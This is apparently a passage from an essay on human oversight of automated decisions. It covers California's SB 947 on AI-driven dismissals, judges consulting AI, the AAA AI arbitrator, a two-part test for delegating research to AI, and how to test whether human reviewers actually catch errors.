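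None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but governments agreed to amend the rules for high-risk systems (Digital Watch, *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, 2026), and the EU adopted the amendments on 29 June (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and courts, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

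### California's rule on dismissals

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies on one "primarily", a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if it cannot corroborate that output or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker must receive a written notice with the contact details of a person who can explain the decision, and can ask for a description of the data the system used about them.

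The penalty is only $500 per violation, but once it is clear that an employer used a system to discipline someone, the employer must prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Unions can waive these protections in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), it would also have covered hiring, promotions, job assignments and independent contractors. SB 947 protects a warehouse worker from losing her job to an unchecked program, but not an applicant whom a similar program rejects. One could defend this difference by arguing that losing a job usually does more harm than not getting one, but it may equally just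 reflect what the governor was willing to sign.

ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, giving both kinds of reason. He said that AI systems had been "prone to errors, bias, and misjudgments", a problem that better systems would remove. He also said that AI must remain a tool under human control, which would apply equally to a system that made no errors.

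Whether reviewers will catch many errors under the law depends on what "corroborate" means. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner recorded nothing for 40 minutes on each of five shifts. A failing battery caused the gaps, but a reviewer opens the scanner log, sees them and confirms the recommendation. This may well count as corroboration, because the law lets a reviewer use the data that produced the output. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation". That would have been more likely to make the reviewer ask the packer what had happened.

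### Judges who consult AI

In February 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit commented on a trial judge's use of AI. The judge had told the *Wall Street Journal* that AI had helped him with parts of a case on Texas election law. The appeals court was reviewing one of his election cases, *La Union del Pueblo Entero v. Abbott*, but wasn't sure whether it was the same one. Judge Edith Jones quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", and added that the public must not think judges outsource their judgment to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* reproduces the passage.

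This was a remark rather than a rule, and it doesn't specify which uses count as substitution. The concern about public perception is also separate from the concern about substitution. The public would perceive nothing wrong if a judge secretly let a model decide every motion, but some people would probably think worse of the court if a judge disclosed using a model to check one definition.

In his lecture on AI judges, Posner described a judge of the second sort, according to the University of Chicago Law School. A federal appeal judge had asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, and disclosed this in an opinion, although the question did not decide the case. Posner also cited surveys suggesting that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, and he expects many to do so quietly. If appeal courts criticize judges who disclose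 their use, more judges may keep quiet, and litigants will find it harder to learn whether a judge relied too heavily on a model.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, sets more detailed limits on the use of its AI arbitrator. Its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the launch in November 2025. The AI arbitrator handles only two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone, and both parties have to opt in. The association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the procedure.

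1. The parties submit their arguments and evidence, and check the AI's summaries of them.
2. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's summary of the main issues, then its analysis of each.
3. The AI drafts an award, which is the arbitrator's equivalent of a judgment.
4. The human arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the final award.

The parties never see the draft. The association reports that early cases finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. These figures are self-reported and are not evidence of whether the awards were right.

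Two answers in the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* illustrate the two kinds of reason. The association answers "Not yet" when asked whether the system suits complex or subjective cases. It expects that limit to change, and Lerner (2026), in *Arbitration*, reported in May that the system would extend to other types of dispute later in the year. When asked what happens if the AI gets a case wrong, the association answers that the award and the accountability remain the human arbitrator's, and it doesn't qualify this with "yet".

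The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which it says uses the same reasoning as the AI arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party uploads its case and receives a complete AI-generated decision that binds nobody. That party may only want to know whether to settle. The association therefore lets its software produce a whole decision, but insists on a human arbitrator when the decision will bind someone.

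### A two-part test for research

Heidari and Mohseni wanted a line that would not move as AI improves, so they assume that AI is already more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human scientists at the core tasks of research. They then use a two-part test to decide what people should keep doing anyway.

- **Human understanding.** Scientists may delegate a task only if their community can still understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and keeps the skills to do so.
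- **Human direction.** Accountable people must keep the judgments about which questions matter and what findings mean for human purposes.

Using an AI system to check a result is acceptable. Suppose a team has tested a new asthma inhaler, analysed the data itself and found that patients' attacks fell from three a year to two. It then asks an AI system to repeat the analysis from the raw data. The team can already explain and defend its analysis, and people still choose the question and decide what the result means. The AI can fix a mislabelled axis on its own, but if it finds a mistake that changes the result, the researchers have to understand the mistake before they accept the correction. Otherwise they could no longer defend their claim.

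But if an AI had also planned and run the analysis, successfully repeating it would make the finding "verified" but not "understood", in Heidari and Mohseni's terms, because nobody could explain why it holds. They say the same of computer-checked proofs that no mathematician has yet understood.

Suppose the inhaler also makes patients' hands shake, and the team asks an AI whether doctors should prescribe it and publishes the answer as its conclusion. Handing over this decision fails on understanding if the researchers can't explain why the AI concluded that the benefit is real, because their colleagues then have no reason to accept the conclusion except that the AI produced it. It also fails on direction, because whether one fewer attack a year is worth a daily tremor depends on what matters to people. The team may still ask the AI for other interpretations of the data. Heidari and Mohseni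 recommend that researchers form their own first, because seeing the AI's interpretation would influence theirs, and that a named author take responsibility for the conclusion.

One objection is that patients may die while scientists try to understand a cure that already works. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before fully understanding it, as they did with general anaesthetics for more than a century and still do with lithium. The published finding should state that nobody can yet explain why the treatment works. In an emergency, a community could decide democratically to suspend the requirement of understanding, though not the requirement of direction. Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent on explaining treatments that work is not available for finding new ones.

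One of their reasons for wanting understanding is that people need it to catch the failures of AI systems. They accept that this reason would weigh less if someone could verify that the systems shared human aims, so the case for their test could weaken. Their other two reasons would still hold: understanding is valuable in itself, and a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue. A patient who cares about science only for its cures may not find the first persuasive, but the second applies to her too, because someone has to decide which diseases scientists work on.

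### Four questions about five decisions

Most of these rules depend on whether a person took part in a decision, and they don't show which part of it an accuracy study could support. Four questions, drawn from the weak points in the transfer argument, can help identify that part: whether there is an agreed measured outcome, whether someone with the right to set the weights has done so, whether feedback arrives to reveal mistakes, and whether the decision's authority depends on who makes it.

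The questions are a synthesis of the evidence and arguments above, not an established test, and nobody has checked whether different people would answer them the same way. The table applies them to five decisions.

| Decision | Agreed measured outcome? | Weights settled? | Feedback? | Does authority depend on who decides? | What accuracy evidence reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detaining a defendant for flight risk | Nearly: missed court dates | Rarely | Within months, for people released | Not for the forecast, but yes for the detention order | The probability of missing court |
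| Sentencing | For rearrest, but not for desert | No | On rearrest only | Yes | The risk of another offence |
| Allocating a kidney | Partly: survival | By published rules, which people dispute | Over years | Yes for the rules, hardly for each match | How long each patient would live with and without it |
| Dismissing a worker | Partly: output, absences | In part, by contract and law | Hardly any after a dismissal | In part | Future output or absence |
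| Setting research priorities | No | No | After decades, for funded projects | Yes, on Heidari and Mohseni's view | Costs, recruitment, the chance that a result will replicate |

The evidence reaches furthest into the flight-risk decision, where the main thing missing is usually a settled ratio of harms, *D*/*H*.

The most important decision in allocating kidneys is which rule to use. In the United States, a computer already ranks the patients for each donated kidney under published rules, and few people want a surgeon to choose by personal preference instead. Suppose a rule gives one point for each year of life a patient would gain and *w* points for each year already spent waiting. A woman of 30 would gain 18 years and has waited one. A man of 58 would gain 8 and has waited six. She scores 18 + *w* and he scores 8 + 6*w*, so he gets the kidney if *w* is more than 2. A better forecast might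 show that she would gain only 16 years, in which case he would get it if *w* is more than 1.6. The people who set *w* have to justify it to both patients, whichever forecast they use.

A dismissal is harder to assess because the employer rarely finds out whether it was a mistake. If a firm sacks a salesman because a model predicts he will have a bad year, it can't find out how he would have done. This is the selective labels problem again, but here there are no lenient judges, whose decisions made the problem manageable in the bail studies. A firm could get some evidence by keeping a random sample of the employees its model flags for dismissal. But even a perfect sales forecast wouldn't settle whether one bad year justifies dismissing someone who has had nine good ones.

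Funders have the same difficulty with the projects they turn down. They could still use a model to predict whether a proposed trial will recruit enough patients, and check the prediction within a year or two. That would help them avoid funding trials that won't finish.

The answers can't be added up into a score, because a decision may belong to a particular person even when its outcome is measured well and feedback comes quickly. A patient's consent to surgery is one example.

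### Reviewers who approve everything

All these lines assume that the human's involvement affects the decision. Ben Green doubted this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveyed 41 such policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. In his view, the policies then make matters worse, because they make a faulty program look safeguarded and let the agency that bought it blame the person assigned to oversee it.

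Suppose an employer's system recommends 200 dismissals a year, of which 20 are mistakes. If a reviewer approves all 200, the mistakes stand, and each worker gets a letter saying that a human confirmed the decision. The reviewer made the decision on paper, but the outcomes would have been the same without her.

A reviewer with a high approval rate may still be checking carefully, though. If the system made only two mistakes in 200, a perfect reviewer would approve 198. The employer could test her by adding invented files with known mistakes and counting how many she catches. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Green's argument is therefore a reason to test human oversight rather than abandon it. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and to submit that evidence to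 public review.

A court or employer should not simply push reviewers to disagree more often, since most of the bail judges who overruled a risk tool made worse decisions than the tool. A reviewer can fail by approving wrong decisions or by changing correct ones, so a test of reviewers needs to include both correct and incorrect decisions.

Catching mistakes is enough if the human is there because AI isn't yet reliable, but not if a person is supposed to make the decision. A reviewer could spot every broken scanner and still accept, without noticing, the program's threshold for how much idleness deserves dismissal. To avoid this, she could write down her own provisional decision before she sees the program's, as Heidari and Mohseni suggest for interpreting results. That takes time, and employers usually buy these programs to save time. Doing it for only a sample of cases would take less.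 The American Arbitration Association, for instance, could have arbitrators decide one case in ten before they read the AI's analysis, and publish how often the outcomes differ from those the AI drafted.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the people nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A reviewer with three minutes per file is in that position. The reviewer's careless signature gives the worker a person to blame, but the executive who set the three-minute limit would be a better person to hold responsible.

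### Decisions that cross the line

A line based on measured outcomes can also move when someone finds a new measure. Bank managers once decided on loans partly by judging an applicant's character. Once lenders had shared enough records of who repaid, a formula could forecast repayment, and the judgment of character became a prediction task. If a proxy can eventually be found for every decision reserved for humans, the four questions reflect what records exist now and give little guidance on who should decide.

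The objection is partly right. For a lender, the change mostly revealed an aim that was already there. The manager had cared about character chiefly because he wanted the money back, and repayment is a good measure of that. Similarly, better records of injuries to children could one day show whether a screening tool finds the families it should, and evidence about accuracy would then apply to more of that decision. If a decision is reserved for humans because nobody could measure its purpose, a good measure is a reason to reconsider reserving it.

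But a proxy can also replace a purpose instead of measuring it. Suppose a company trains a model on past sentences and markets its output as "the deserved sentence". The model now has a measured outcome and gets feedback every day as judges pass new sentences, so two answers in the sentencing row would seem to change from "no" to "yes". Even if the model matches judges' sentences very closely, someone who believes that courts have punished drug users far too harshly for 40 years has no more reason than before to accept its output.

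One way to tell the two apart is to ask people who already disagree whether the new measure would settle their dispute, ideally before they know whose side it favours. A cautious loan officer and a generous one can both accept repayment records as showing who was right about an applicant, but a retributivist and a reformer would not accept the average of past sentences as settling their dispute. This method can fail because people sometimes agree on a bad measure. Hospitals, for example, used health costs to measure need until researchers showed that this left some patients out.

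Legislators could make such shifts easier to notice by writing down the reason for each reservation. California could have set a review date, say 2032, for the part of its law that guards against errors, and asked for evidence by then on how many mistaken dismissals the reviewers had caught. The worker's right to speak to a person who can explain the decision would need no such date. But a bill that leaves its reasons mixed can win votes both from people who distrust today's software and from people who would object to any software, however good, deciding who loses their job.
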